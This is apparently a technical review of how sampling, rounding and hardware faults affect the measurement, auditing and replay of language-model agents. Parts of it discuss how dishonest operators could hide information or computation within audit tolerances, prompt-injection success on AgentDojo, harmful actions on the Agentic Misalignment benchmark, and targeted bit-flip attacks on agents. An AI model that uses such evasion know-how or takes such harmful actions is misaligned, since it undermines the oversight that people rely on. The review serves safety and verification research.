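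For sampled agents, this is strong evidence that testing one wording reveals little about how an agent will respond to another. It supports the rejoinder about greedy agents less directly because the replies were sampled. At a risk of 19%, the greedy reply may well still be harmless, and Angell and colleagues note that greedy replies would not reveal many of these shifts.

Many measurements together are more useful for prediction than one. Angell and colleagues put 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests in a test set and used it to forecast the highest risk in the rest. If F(t) is the share of test requests with a risk of at most t, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds t is

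1 − F(t)^n

The forecasts were close to the results. But the split was random, so rewordings of the same request almost always ended up on both sides of it. The forecasts therefore worked for new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than forecasting for new requests.

### Whether the judge could have produced the result

Even a tiny error rate in the judge matters a great deal when it checks 10,000 replies to each request. If it wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, the chance of at least one false alarm per request is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%, which is almost exactly the figure for Qwen.

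Angell and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that such judges make mistakes, but they don't report a false-alarm rate or a human check of the judge. The agreement between importance sampling and ordinary sampling doesn't test the judge, because both methods use the same one and would repeat its mistakes.

The results limit how common false alarms could be. If false alarms were equally likely for every reply, their rate could be at most about 2 in 100,000, because a higher rate would have pushed Olmo's result above 17.9%. Explaining Llama 3.1 8B's 74.0% by false alarms alone would take a rate of about 13 in 100,000. At Olmo's limit, false alarms would account for only 17.9% of Llama's requests too, so most of Llama's result would have to be real. Olmo's result could still consist entirely of false alarms.

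This reasoning fails if the judge makes more mistakes on some models than on others. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives reasons to expect that. Earlier researchers found, for example, that judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Llama might similarly have a habit that causes the judge to raise false alarms seven times as often as it does for Olmo.

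This objection applies much less to the rewording results because they used only 100 replies per request. Even a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 replies would then flag just 1% of requests, far below the 31% to 64% in the table. The evidence that wording changes the risk is therefore stronger than the evidence for the headline figures.

Other studies have measured how much judge errors matter. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025), two people checked 400 replies flagged by the StrongREJECT judge, and false alarms often affected attacks with repeated sampling less than greedy ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a case where the attack that seemed most successful ranked last after correcting for false alarms. It recommends collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first.

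Requiring at least five flags instead of one would help here. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one false alarm in 10,000 replies is 63%, but the chance of five or more is only about 0.4%. However, requiring five flags would miss some truly rare harms, and it wouldn't help if the judge consistently misread the replies to a particular request. People would still have to read some flagged replies, but the headline figures are based on about 880 combinations of model and request, so reading a few for each would be feasible.

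### An experiment that would settle it

None of these studies compared how well people can forecast a greedy agent and a sampled one on new wordings. To test this, researchers could run greedy and sampled versions of one agent on an engine that gives identical logits every time. They would show forecasters how both versions handled a few hundred tasks. Other people would then reword those tasks and write some new ones. For each reworded or new task, the forecasters would estimate the probability that each version takes a certain action, such as escalating a case, without running the agent.

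The Brier score is suitable for grading these forecasts. It is the average of (f − y)², where f is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the action occurs and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. Rabanser and colleagues use it to grade agents' confidence in their own work, but it works equally well for an outsider's forecasts.

Suppose the sampled version escalates each case with a probability of 30%. Even a perfect forecaster would have an average score of 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, because the draw is unpredictable. The greedy version always gives the same answer to the same wording, so a perfect score of 0 is possible. But a forecaster who knew only that 30% of wordings lead to escalation would forecast 30% every time and also average 0.21. If forecasters scored close to 0.21 on the greedy version, varied wording would be making it almost as hard to predict as the sampled version. A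 score near 0 would mean that greedy decoding had made the agent predictable as well as repeatable.

Rare harms need a different score, because a forecaster who always said "never" would do very well on an action that occurs one time in 10,000. One option is to measure each forecast's error in powers of ten, as Jones and colleagues did in their work on forecasting rare behaviour. With 900 test queries and 90,000 new ones, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the greedy version, the forecast would be the share of wordings that lead to a harmful reply. The new set should include requests that don't appear in the test set in any wording, and people should check the replies that the judge flags.

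## Whether an audit must reproduce outputs exactly

When an auditor reruns a request and gets a different reply, the two servers may only have rounded differently. But the provider's software may also have a bug, the provider may be running a cheaper model than it advertises, or someone may have tampered with the reply. Researchers disagree about whether an auditor can tell these cases apart using statistics that allow for some rounding differences, or has to reproduce every bit of the output.

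### A bug that went unnoticed for weeks

In 2025, a bug in the software that serves Anthropic's Claude models made their replies worse for weeks before the company detected it. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the bug stopped the most likely tokens from being picked. Some people who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters back, and some got code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic's status log for the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company had identified several root causes by September 12 and closed the incident on September 17.

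Rerunning requests and counting mismatches would not have been enough to find the bug, because healthy servers also produce mismatches. Karvonen and colleagues cite a Thinking Machines Lab test in which a large Qwen model gave 80 different replies to the same prompt across 1,000 runs with greedy decoding.

Customers who rent an open-weight model face the same problem. An agent acts by calling tools, and tests of companies that serve the open-weight model Kimi K2 found that some companies' versions were only 61% to 72% similar to a reference version on rough measures of tool calling.

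### Scoring tokens against a shared seed

In Token-DiFR, a method that Karvonen and colleagues propose, the provider generates a reply using a seed that the auditor also knows. The auditor then runs the prompt and the whole reply through a trusted copy of the model in one pass to get the logits at every position. Because this copy reads the provider's tokens instead of generating its own, an early difference doesn't spoil all the later comparisons. Reading a reply this way is often three to five times faster than generating it.

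The auditor then repeats the provider's random draws. Under the Gumbel-max trick described earlier, the seed fixes the noise g for every candidate token, so the auditor can work out which token should have won. If that token is a and the provider reported token b, the score for the position is

(ℓ_a + T · g_a) − (ℓ_b + T · g_b)

where ℓ is the auditor's logit for a token and T is the temperature. The score is zero if the tokens match, and it grows the further the reported token falls behind the expected one.

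In the customer-service example, the totals with noise were 2.10 for looking up the order, 2.59 for escalating and 1.20 for denying the request. A provider scores 0 if it reports "escalate", 0.49 if it reports "look up" and 1.39 if it reports "deny". A rounding shift of 0.02 could not explain a score of 0.49 or 1.39.

A single large gap still proves little, because honest runs occasionally produce one. On Qwen3-8B, about one honest token in 1,000 had a gap above 0.21, and about one in 10,000 had a gap above 1.89. The auditor therefore caps extreme scores, averages them over many tokens, and compares the average with a threshold set from runs known to be honest.

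More than 98% of tokens usually match exactly between honest setups. But a model compressed to 4 bits per weight, which needs less memory, also matched the original on 92% to 93% of tokens. Even with the wrong seed, 76% to 85% matched, because many tokens are nearly certain whatever the noise. An auditor needs more tokens to detect subtler changes. This table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, as the chance that a randomly chosen faulty batch of tokens scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. For a useless test, that chance would be 50%.

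| Change by the provider | 30 tokens | 300 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 98.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 86.7% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Stored keys and values compressed to 8 bits | 69.5% | 92.2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1 | 51.5% | 55.6% | 70.2% | 76.9% |

Karvonen and colleagues also simulated a bug that made the software ignore the logits for 1% of tokens and pick at random from the top candidates. Averaging the scores missed one version of this bug on Qwen3-30B-A3B, but a variant that counted only the largest gaps separated the faulty batches perfectly with 10,000 tokens. They didn't test Anthropic's bug, which should have been easier to catch because excluding the most likely token creates a gap wherever that token should have been picked.

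The shared seed makes the test hard to fool. Without a seed, an auditor can still check how likely the provider's tokens are on average under the trusted model, but a provider using a compressed model can adjust the temperature until that average looks right. In the experiments, this adjustment left the simpler check little better than guessing.

A companion method, Activation-DiFR, needs far fewer tokens. The provider records a short fingerprint of the model's internal activations by multiplying them by a random matrix that the auditor also has. The auditor computes its own fingerprint in the same way and measures the distance between the two. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression almost perfectly. However, the fingerprint covers only the computation of the logits, not the choice of token, so the method would miss a bug like Anthropic's.

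Both methods require the model's weights. A company can use them on its own service, and anyone can use them on an open-weight model, but a customer can't check a closed model this way.

### Deciding which runs count as honest

The threshold depends on which setups the auditor accepts as honest. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted two types of GPU for Qwen3-30B-A3B, honest scores varied so much that they hid a temperature change of 0.1. A few thousand tokens were enough to detect that change when the auditor's hardware and software matched the provider's. Another widely used inference program was supposed to run the same model, but it differed from the reference about as much as 8-bit compression of the stored keys and values did. The researchers excluded it from the honest group and acknowledge that the user decides whether to tolerate such a difference.

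An honest provider can therefore fail the test. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level*, a 2026 workshop paper, studies models that an attacker has built to behave normally at full precision and maliciously once compressed. With a full-precision reference, Token-DiFR also flagged honest 4-bit models as adversarial. Comparing each model with an honest one at the same precision removed these false alarms, and the test still caught every malicious model. Flagging a 4-bit model is an error if the provider openly sells it as 4-bit, but not if the provider promised full precision, because then the auditor wants to know about the compression.

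A small audit of real services shows how hard a high score can be to interpret. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B, using greedy decoding, which doesn't require a shared seed. Groq's scores were close to those of the full-precision model, and SiliconFlow's were close to those of the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three diverged more. Two of them were using an older conversation format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. The test correctly detected a difference, but people had to read the replies to find out what it was. A dishonest company could also pass such a check by serving the full model only when a customer asks for greedy decoding.

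### Random audits and disputes

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) extends the tolerant approach to closed models. The provider first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its full-precision model, which fixes the weights without revealing them. It also logs the logits behind every reply. An auditor sends requests that look like any customer's, then asks for proof of how far the logged logits were from those of the committed model. For LLaMA3-70B, the distance exceeded a certain threshold for 0.017% of tokens in honest runs, 1.7% with an 8-bit version, and 11% when the provider substituted a much smaller model.

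The test can miss most bad replies and still catch a cheating provider over many audits. It flagged 1.3% to 10.3% of requests served by 8-bit models. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the test flags 1% of those, each audited request has a 0.1% chance of exposing the cheating, so about 3,000 audits give a 95% chance of catching it (1 − 0.999^3000). Logging slowed the service by at most 1%. Producing a proof took 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary inference, but the provider has to produce very few.

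The reported false-alarm rate, below 1 in 100,000, is extrapolated from a few thousand requests. Guo and colleagues present their system as needing no trusted hardware, but their prototype computed the proofs inside a protected area of a processor, so the auditor had to trust the chip's maker. Purely cryptographic proofs would remove that need but are very slow. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only a random sample of a model's calculations, yet one inference and its proof took about 13.9 hours, nearly all of it spent running the model in integer arithmetic.

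*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) checks a result only if someone objects. The provider posts its output, which becomes final unless a challenger reruns the model within a set time and finds too large a difference. If the challenger does, the two sides divide the computation into parts and find the first part where their numbers differ by more than the tolerance. They keep dividing that part in the same way until a single operation remains, such as one matrix multiplication. A neutral party checks only that operation. With two parts per round, the search took 11 to 13 rounds for the four models tested.

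This final check can use either of two tolerances. One is the worst rounding error that the rules of floating-point arithmetic allow. The other is based on differences measured across four types of GPU and is 100 to 1,000 times tighter for language models. When Yao and colleagues altered the intermediate numbers of Qwen3-8B as far as the worst-case tolerance allowed, they changed its output in up to 2.4% of attempts, but they never changed it when they stayed within the measured tolerance.

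They report that the required settings add only 0.3% to response time. But both versions they compared used 32-bit arithmetic, which is several times slower than the 16-bit arithmetic most services use.

Tolerances also cause a problem when the model picks a token, because two honest machines may pick different tokens when the top scores are nearly tied. Yao and colleagues suggest agreeing on a rule in advance, such as taking the alphabetically first token among those within a set margin of the top score. This would settle the near tie between 2.00 and 1.99 in the customer-service example. But if the margin were 0.1 and a second token trailed by almost exactly 0.1, rounding would decide whether that token fell within the margin, and the two machines could disagree again. Gaps close to the margin may be about as common as gaps close to zero.

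### Predicting a GPU's rounding

Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) that auditors don't need a tolerance, because the rounding only looks random. Cankaya ran the same input ten times on each of seven GPU models, with ordinary software and no special settings, and every run on a given model produced identical bits. Different cards of the same model also agreed, as did the H100 and the newer H200, which have the same arithmetic circuits.

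An auditor can therefore match a provider's output exactly by rerunning the request under the same conditions. The provider has to record the GPU model, the exact weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among GPUs, and the batch size at each step. Of these, only the batch size changes constantly, and it is a single whole number. The content of other customers' requests never affected the result in these tests, so an auditor should not normally need to see those requests. Mixture-of-experts models that limit how many tokens each expert takes could be an exception.

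An auditor without the same GPU can imitate it in software. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and reproduces each rounding step of a language model on an NVIDIA GPU. It copies how the chip's matrix circuits line up several products, cut off the bits that don't fit, and add what remains, as well as the order in which the GPU's software combines these sums. For functions such as exponentials, which GPUs approximate in their own way, the program looks up results in tables measured on a real chip. One table covers every 32-bit input and takes up 4 gigabytes.

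The emulator reproduced parts of Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on four types of GPU. In one test, it matched all 71 million intermediate values from an attention layer on a 4,000-token input. It also matched a complete pass through all 36 layers on an A100. It failed in one case. On an H100 with a 100-token input, 37.9% of the values from one operation were wrong because NVIDIA's software had switched to a secret kernel. The emulator doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, training, or other manufacturers' chips.

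Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, worked out the rounding rules of NVIDIA's matrix circuits by testing them with chosen inputs. To learn which products a chip adds together first, they gave one group of products very large values that cancel to zero and made the other products tiny. The tiny values would survive if the chip added up the large group separately, but would be rounded away if it combined them with the large numbers. The rules differ between generations of chips. For one short sum whose exact answer is 0.002, an A100 gives 0.0020 and an L40S gives 0.

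Badash and colleagues' simulator matched the GPU on all 100,000 random pairs of 16-by-16 matrices they tried. Unlike Cankaya's, it handles only matrix multiplication, and they leave attention and complete models to future work.

Another option is to make different GPUs produce the same outputs. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes kernels whose order of addition depends only on the size of the matrices. With these kernels, a model's linear layers, which multiply their inputs by the model's weights, gave identical outputs on three generations of NVIDIA GPU. EigenCloud's earlier conclusion that nobody can engineer around the differences between architectures was therefore too pessimistic, at least for these layers.

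### Where exact matching fails or becomes slow

Exact matching doesn't work if the software uses atomic additions, whose order depends on timing. Cankaya found these only in certain kernels that unpack compressed integer weights. Qwen3-8B gave varying results with one such kernel and identical results with another. Kimi-K2-Thinking's results also varied for this reason. A provider can usually avoid the problem by choosing a different kernel, but an auditor has to know which kernel the provider used.

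Exact replay may fail even when the model and input are fixed. *Seal, Then Sample* reports that only 16 of 20 repeated GPU inferences matched token for token under those conditions. The order of floating-point operations caused the mismatches, but the paper doesn't identify the kernel responsible. An operator who intends to rely on exact replay should test it on its own system before an incident.

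Software emulation is also slow, so Cankaya proposes checking a random sample. Checking 3,200 requests would give about a 96% chance of exposing a provider that misreports 0.1% of its records. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, Cankaya estimates that checking this many requests a day would take about three server processors without the overhead of emulation, and at least ten times as many with it.

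That allowance for overhead looks optimistic. Badash and colleagues' simulator took about 50 seconds to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on an Apple M4 Pro, or about 2.7 billion operations per second. At that speed, emulating Cankaya's 3,200 requests would take about 16,000 such processors a full day. The real number should be lower, because the code is an unoptimized first version and a server processor is faster. An auditor who has the same type of GPU as the provider can avoid emulation.

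When exact replay works, a mismatch rules out harmless rounding but doesn't prove cheating, because a bug, an incomplete record or a defective chip could also cause it.

### What a tolerance can hide

Cankaya is mainly concerned with operators who will cheat wherever they are unlikely to be caught. An example is a country that has agreed to limit its AI development and lets a rival's inspectors monitor its chips. If the inspectors accept a range of outputs as honest, the operator could choose among them to send hidden information out of a monitored facility or to cover up computation missing from its records. Statistical tests can limit how much an operator hides this way, but can't reduce it to zero.

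Cankaya replayed computations from one type of GPU on another without correcting for the different rounding. Switching between two 4-bit formats produced a discrepancy 21 to 27 times the usual difference between the GPUs, but a change in the batch size could not be distinguished from that usual difference. Inspectors who tolerate ordinary hardware differences would therefore not notice from the outputs that a server was processing extra, unreported requests. Exact replay would often expose the wrong batch size, because some of the bits would differ.

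This conflicts with the deterministic engines described earlier. Batch-invariant kernels make replay easier because outputs don't depend on the batch size, so nobody has to record it, but inspectors can no longer infer it from the outputs. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require operators to use kernels whose rounding depends on whatever the inspectors want to check.

A tolerance is even riskier in training. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a system for checking companies that fine-tune models for others, requires every bit to match because a dishonest company could otherwise make many small changes that each fall within the tolerance. These changes stay in the weights and could add up to a noticeably different model. Inference for a single reply starts from the same weights every time, and Yao and colleagues found that small permitted errors within one pass did not naturally build up. An agent's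 run is between these two cases because its weights don't change, but each accepted token becomes part of the input for the next step.

Whether an audit needs exact matching therefore depends on what the auditor suspects. A company that wants to save money has to use a cheaper model or format on many requests, and tolerant tests are good at detecting that. An operator trying to conceal something may need only a few small deviations, which tolerant tests often miss.

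### Tracing one harmful action

Certifying a service requires different evidence from investigating a single action. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a test on 5,000 to 10,000 tokens verifies the batch as a whole, not each reply in it. A command that deletes a database may be only 30 tokens long. The table above shows that at that length, a batch from the 4-bit model scored higher than an honest one only 87% of the time.

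Checking only a sample of replies also makes rare tampering hard to catch, even when the auditor can match every bit. If someone alters one reply in 100,000 and an auditor checks 3,000 replies a day, the auditor has only about a 3% chance each day of checking an altered one. After an incident, the investigator at least knows which reply to examine.

The investigator needs more than the record Cankaya lists to replay that reply exactly, because an agent's action also depends on events outside the model.

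| What to record | Why the replay could differ without it |
|---|---|
| Weights, GPU model, software versions, division among GPUs | The arithmetic may round differently |
| Batch size at every step | The order of addition may change |
| Seed and sampling settings | The software may draw a different token |
| Full input, including the system prompt and earlier steps | The model would be answering a different request |
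| Every tool result, in order of arrival | A webpage or database may have changed since |
| Clock times, timeouts and discarded caches | The agent may have reacted to a delay, or the server may have recomputed stored values |

Timing can affect an agent's outputs in ways that are easy to overlook. If a search takes too long, the agent may give up and act without the result. If the agent runs two tools at once, the order in which they finish determines the order of the text that the model reads next. A slow tool can also change the rounding in the model's calculations if the server clears the agent's cache while the agent waits.

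Logs rarely need this much detail for their usual purposes. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an AI tool for safety engineers that logs the time and length of every model call, along with a hash of the prompt and the reply. The paper says exact repetition can't be guaranteed when outside companies run the model, so the log is meant to prove only what the tool sent and received. By default, it keeps the hashes but not the text. An investigator could therefore confirm that a saved prompt was genuine but could not recover one that nobody had saved.

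*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes that agents' developers declare how closely a replay will match the original output. They can promise identical output (a "full" commitment) or that a certain share of characters will match (a "statistical" one). For agents that write prose, the proposed minimum is only 10%. The paper reports an average match of 11.4% between outputs from different providers' models, although it says that such outputs fall well below the threshold. An agent running on the wrong provider's model could therefore pass.

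An investigator who can't replay an action exactly can still learn a lot from an approximate replay. Given the full input, the investigator can use a trusted copy of the model to find how likely the harmful action was. If the model would delete the database 30% of the time, the developer has a problem to fix, however rounding affected that run. If the probability is one in a billion, ordinary rounding is a poor explanation, and the investigator should suspect a bug, a defective chip or tampering. Only an exact replay can show whether the recorded system, working as declared, would have taken that action on that run. This matters most when two actions were almost equally likely, because a tiny deliberate change could then have tipped the choice, and an investigator with only an approximate replay could not distinguish that change from rounding.

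## Whether bit flips change what agents do

An investigator who suspects that a defective chip caused a harmful action needs to know what hardware faults usually do to an agent. The most direct evidence is an experiment, published by Rubey and colleagues in October 2026, that deliberately corrupted the models behind running agents.

The researchers ran agents 6,814 times across 218 tasks, including more than 4,300 runs with a fault. For each faulty run, they picked one of the model's billions of weights at random and flipped two of its bits, one more than simple error-correcting memory can repair. The bits stayed flipped until the run ended, while the tools and the rest of the software worked normally.

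The tasks came from three benchmarks. In HomeBench, an agent turns a request into commands for smart-home devices. In AgentDojo, an agent uses tools over several steps and may encounter a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has planted in the text it reads. In Agentic Misalignment, an agent makes serious decisions on its own, and the benchmark records whether it takes a harmful action. The main model was Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters.

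### Garbled output, repaired calls and wrong actions

Accuracy on the home-control tasks fell from 75.6% to 71.4%. Faults would cause a drop of that size if they ruined about one run in 18 and had no effect on the others.

Some faults ruined runs completely by causing a "token storm", in which the model repeats a single token until it reaches its output limit. On AgentDojo, storms occurred in 1.3% to 11.3% of faulted runs, depending on the model, and no agent recovered from one. AgentDojo ends a run when a turn contains no valid action, so the agents had no chance to try again. Another try might also have failed, because the corrupted weight would still have been in use.

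Agents did better after malformed tool calls, which the tool can't carry out, and completed the user's task in 3.3% to 25.9% of cases. Some noticed that nothing had changed and sent a corrected call, while others found the mistake by comparing the call with the tool's specification.

With faults, 61.4% of the tool calls by Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model, were malformed. Rubey and colleagues give no figure for runs without faults, so it is unclear how many malformed calls the faults caused. The model probably makes many malformed calls even without faults, because it completed more tasks with them than without.

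Across the benchmarks, faults increased average output by 38.0%. Runs with token storms produced 96.0% of the extra tokens, and all the other runs together account for an increase of only about 1.5%. The researchers attribute the increase to recovery, but the runs with token storms never recovered.

In a few runs, the agent wrote fluently and made a well-formed call that did the wrong thing. One agent misread a number, another changed a transaction without justification, and a third escalated a matter to the wrong place. Software that checks only whether a call is well formed would accept these calls. The researchers don't report how often these errors happened.

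### Which bits and components matter

The number format explains why some flips, as in the earlier example of 0.5, barely change a value while others make it enormous. A bfloat16 number has one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent e and seven for a fraction f, and its value is normally

± 2^(e − 127) · (1 + f/128)

For a weight of 1/64, e is 121 and f is 0. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes f to 1, which makes the weight less than 1% larger. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128 to e, which multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸. The other 16-bit format, FP16, has only five exponent bits, so the same flip adds 16 to the exponent and multiplies the weight by 65,536.

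| Bit flipped in a weight of 0.015625 | bfloat16 | FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.01575 | 0.01564 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.0078 | 0.0078 |
| Top exponent bit | 5.3 × 10³⁶ | 1,024 |

The model multiplies each weight by an input and adds the product to thousands of others. A change of 0.0001 in one weight usually makes little difference to the sum, but a weight of 10³⁶ makes the other products negligible.

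In *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) injected more than 13 million faults into models without tools. Flips of the top exponent bit caused the largest share of wrong outputs, and flips confined to the fraction bits never produced garbled text. Of three floating-point formats, bfloat16 was the most vulnerable and FP16 the least. When the researchers compressed a model's weights to 4-bit or 8-bit integers, faults hardly reduced its accuracy.

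In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) mostly flipped single bits in FP16 numbers. On a set of yes-or-no questions, Microsoft's small Phi model scored 84.00% without faults, 62.79% when the flip hit the top exponent bit, and between 80.46% and 92.89% when it hit one of the other bits. Flips are unlikely to have made the model nine points better, so the differences among the other bits are probably mostly noise.

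In a further test by Huang and colleagues, Phi's average score over 13 tasks was 65.5% without faults, 64.0% with one flipped bit in a weight and 61.9% with two. Two flips thus lowered the score by slightly more than twice as much as one. This may be because two random flips in a 16-bit weight include the top exponent bit 12.5% of the time, compared with 6.25% for one flip.

The 12.5% is also close to the 11.3% of Qwen3.6-27B's faulted runs that ended in token storms, though Rubey and colleagues don't state which number format they used. The storm rates for Qwen3.8-27B and Granite4.1-30B, an IBM model, were only 1.3% and 4.8%. If those models also used bfloat16, they must often have run with an enormous weight without a token storm.

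The location of the fault matters too. Huang and colleagues found that arithmetic errors did the most damage in the last three or four layers, where little computation remains to dampen them. Within a layer, the most sensitive step was reducing a long list of intermediate values to a shorter one. Sun and colleagues flipped bits in the routers of a mixture-of-experts model. This changed the choice of experts in 78.6% of trials, but the wording of the output changed in fewer than half of those trials.

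Bit flips can still break a model that stores its weights as integers. In 500 trials, *Rotated Robustness* (2026) flipped about one in every 3,300 weight bits of a small model with 8-bit integer weights. The model broke down in 26 trials and stayed close to normal in most of the others. In some of those 26, a single flip was enough to reproduce the damage. An attacker can search for such flips. In *Targeted Bit-flip Attacks on LLM-based Agents*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used chosen flips to change agents' answers and tool calls.

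### Whether the safety results exceed chance

Random faults had inconsistent average effects on safety. Each cell in this table gives the rate without faults, then the rate with them.

| Model | Harmful actions (Agentic Misalignment) | Successful prompt injections (AgentDojo) | Tasks completed (AgentDojo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33.3% → 42.2% | 32.7% → 32.5% | 56.0% → 52.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.6% → 3.4% | 2.6% → 3.0% | 51.0% → 57.0% |
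| Granite4.1-30B | 5.6% → 4.5% | 51.3% → 49.7% | 32.0% → 28.4% |

Harmful actions rose from 33.3% to 42.2% with bit flips, but agents also vary from run to run without any fault, so some or all of the rise may be due to chance. Rubey and colleagues give no error bars and don't state how many runs are behind each percentage. They call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effect of faults from ordinary variation.

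The two rates would fit 18 harmful actions in 54 clean runs and 38 in 90 faulted ones. With those counts, the difference of 8.9 points has a standard error of about 8.3 points, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. The standard error could be somewhat smaller if some scenarios almost always lead to harm and others almost never do. Detecting a real difference of this size 80% of the time would take about 460 runs of each kind. In the other two models, the decreases would come from only three or four harmful runs in each condition.

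Qwen3.8-27B's six-point gain in completed tasks is another sign of noise. Corrupting a random weight is unlikely to improve an agent, so chance can probably move these scores by several points. The drop in home-control accuracy is easier to believe because HomeBench had the most runs of any benchmark and token storms are an obvious cause.

On a deterministic engine, researchers could compare each faulted run with a clean run that used the same seed, and any difference would come from the fault. But a changed run doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has become more dangerous. A tiny change in one weight, like a rounding difference, can change which of two nearly tied tokens the agent picks without making harmful actions more common overall. To find out whether a fault makes harmful actions more common, researchers need many runs with that same fault.

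### One fault chosen for its effect

Rubey and colleagues picked a random two-bit flip that had coincided with a successful prompt injection, then ran the corrupted Qwen3.6-27B on all the AgentDojo tasks. Injections succeeded 43.0% of the time, up from 31.0%. The share of completed tasks rose slightly, from 56.0% to 58.0%, so an operator who monitored only task success would have noticed nothing wrong. On the tasks involving Slack, a workplace messaging service, the success rate of injections rose from 57.0% to 92.0%.

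The researchers chose this fault for its effect, so the result doesn't show how common such faults are. But most of the replayed tasks weren't used to choose the fault, so they are a fair test of it. The paper doesn't give the number of runs, which determines how convincing the test is. Chance would produce a gap of at least 12 points about 8% of the time with 100 runs on each side, but less than once in 10,000 times with 500. The Slack figure is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the researchers singled it out after seeing the results.

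The average results don't rule out more faults of this kind. If one fault in 50 raised the success rate of injections by 12 points and the rest had no effect, the average would rise by 0.24 points, too little to distinguish from noise. Researchers could estimate how common such faults are by replaying about a hundred faults chosen without looking at their effects.

### Faults in weights and faults in arithmetic

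The common error-correcting scheme described earlier would normally detect faults like the ones in this experiment, though it couldn't correct them. The experiment is therefore most relevant to memory without error correction, or to weights that change before they reach protected memory. It also puts both flips in one weight, but a 256-bit block holds 16 such weights, so two random flips in a block would fall in the same weight only about 6% of the time.

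Most of the silent errors that ByteDance traced came from faulty circuits rather than memory. *ReaLM* (2025) accordingly relies on error correction to handle memory faults and studies only temporary errors in arithmetic. It also assumes that lasting faults are fairly easy to detect, but standard tests missed most of the defective GPUs in the ByteDance studies.

Errors in a model's weights can spread further than errors in its arithmetic. In one example traced by Sun and colleagues, a corrupted weight affected one value for every token in the text, then all the values after the next layer. In another, a wrong sum at first affected only a single token, and the following normalization step removed most of the error. On grade-school mathematics problems, weight faults garbled 13.28% of outputs, compared with about 1% for arithmetic faults.

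Huang and colleagues found an exception in multiple-choice tests, where arithmetic errors did more damage than weight errors if they occurred while the model was producing its first token, which is usually the answer. Agents write much longer outputs, so a lasting weight fault has more chances to affect the result.

A defective chip's errors come and go, so they don't quite match either kind of artificial fault. When Lei and colleagues repeated the same multiplication about 920,000 times on a faulty GPU, they saw three wrong results: a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, and infinity.

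Flipping bits uniformly at random may also exaggerate the most dangerous errors. When Tung and colleagues simulated circuit faults, exponent bits flipped least often, and fewer than 40% of the corrupted values had only one flipped bit. But a single fault in the control circuits often corrupted 20% to 75% of the output of one of the GPU's processor units, far more than one weight.

The type of fault determines which checks work. Huang and colleagues propose generating the first token twice and comparing the results. This caught 82.20% of the damaging arithmetic faults in their tests and delayed the first token by only 3.37%. This check would usually miss a corrupted weight, because both attempts would use the same corrupted weight. An operator can find a corrupted weight by comparing a checksum of the weights with one from a clean copy, but this wouldn't detect a circuit that adds incorrectly.

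### What an estimate of the real risk needs

For an operator, the expected harm from hardware faults over a year is roughly

F · u · n · a · h

where F is the number of faults, u is the share that nobody detects in time, n is the average number of runs that an undetected fault corrupts, a is the share of corrupted runs in which the agent acts differently, and h is the average harm when it does.

| Quantity | Best figure available | What is missing |
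|---|---|---|
| Faults (F) | About one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours of training (Lei and colleagues) | A rate for servers that run agents |
| Share undetected (u) | 15 of those 18 incidents caused no visible failure | The share for agents, with the operator's own checks |
| Runs corrupted per fault (n) | Defective GPUs failed on anything from every replay to one in 100 million (Zheng and colleagues) | How often agents' requests trigger the faults |
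| Share with a changed action (a) | Home-control accuracy fell by 4.2 points (Rubey and colleagues) | The same measurement for faulty circuits, and a count of fluent wrong actions |
| Harm per changed action (h) | None | A figure for each agent's tools and permissions |

At the rate seen in training, a service with 10,000 GPUs would have about 45 incidents a year, but the number of runs each incident would corrupt is far less certain. A defective GPU that handled 1,000 agent runs a day for 30 days would corrupt 30,000 runs if it corrupted every one. If it corrupted one run in 100 million, the chance of it corrupting any of those 30,000 would be about 1 in 3,300.

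Multiplying the figures in the table would also combine different kinds of fault, since the first three come from defective GPUs in training and the fourth comes from flipped weights in agents. The drop in accuracy can also understate how often faults change what an agent does, because a fault can make an agent fail one task and succeed at another, and the two changes cancel out in the average.

Some faults crash the program before they can affect the agent's actions. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped bits in individual GPU instructions and recorded crashes separately from silent errors. Because they counted any changed token as a silent error, their count doesn't give the share of faults that change an action. Measuring that share would require running agents on GPUs known to be defective and comparing their tool calls with those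 of agents on healthy ones.

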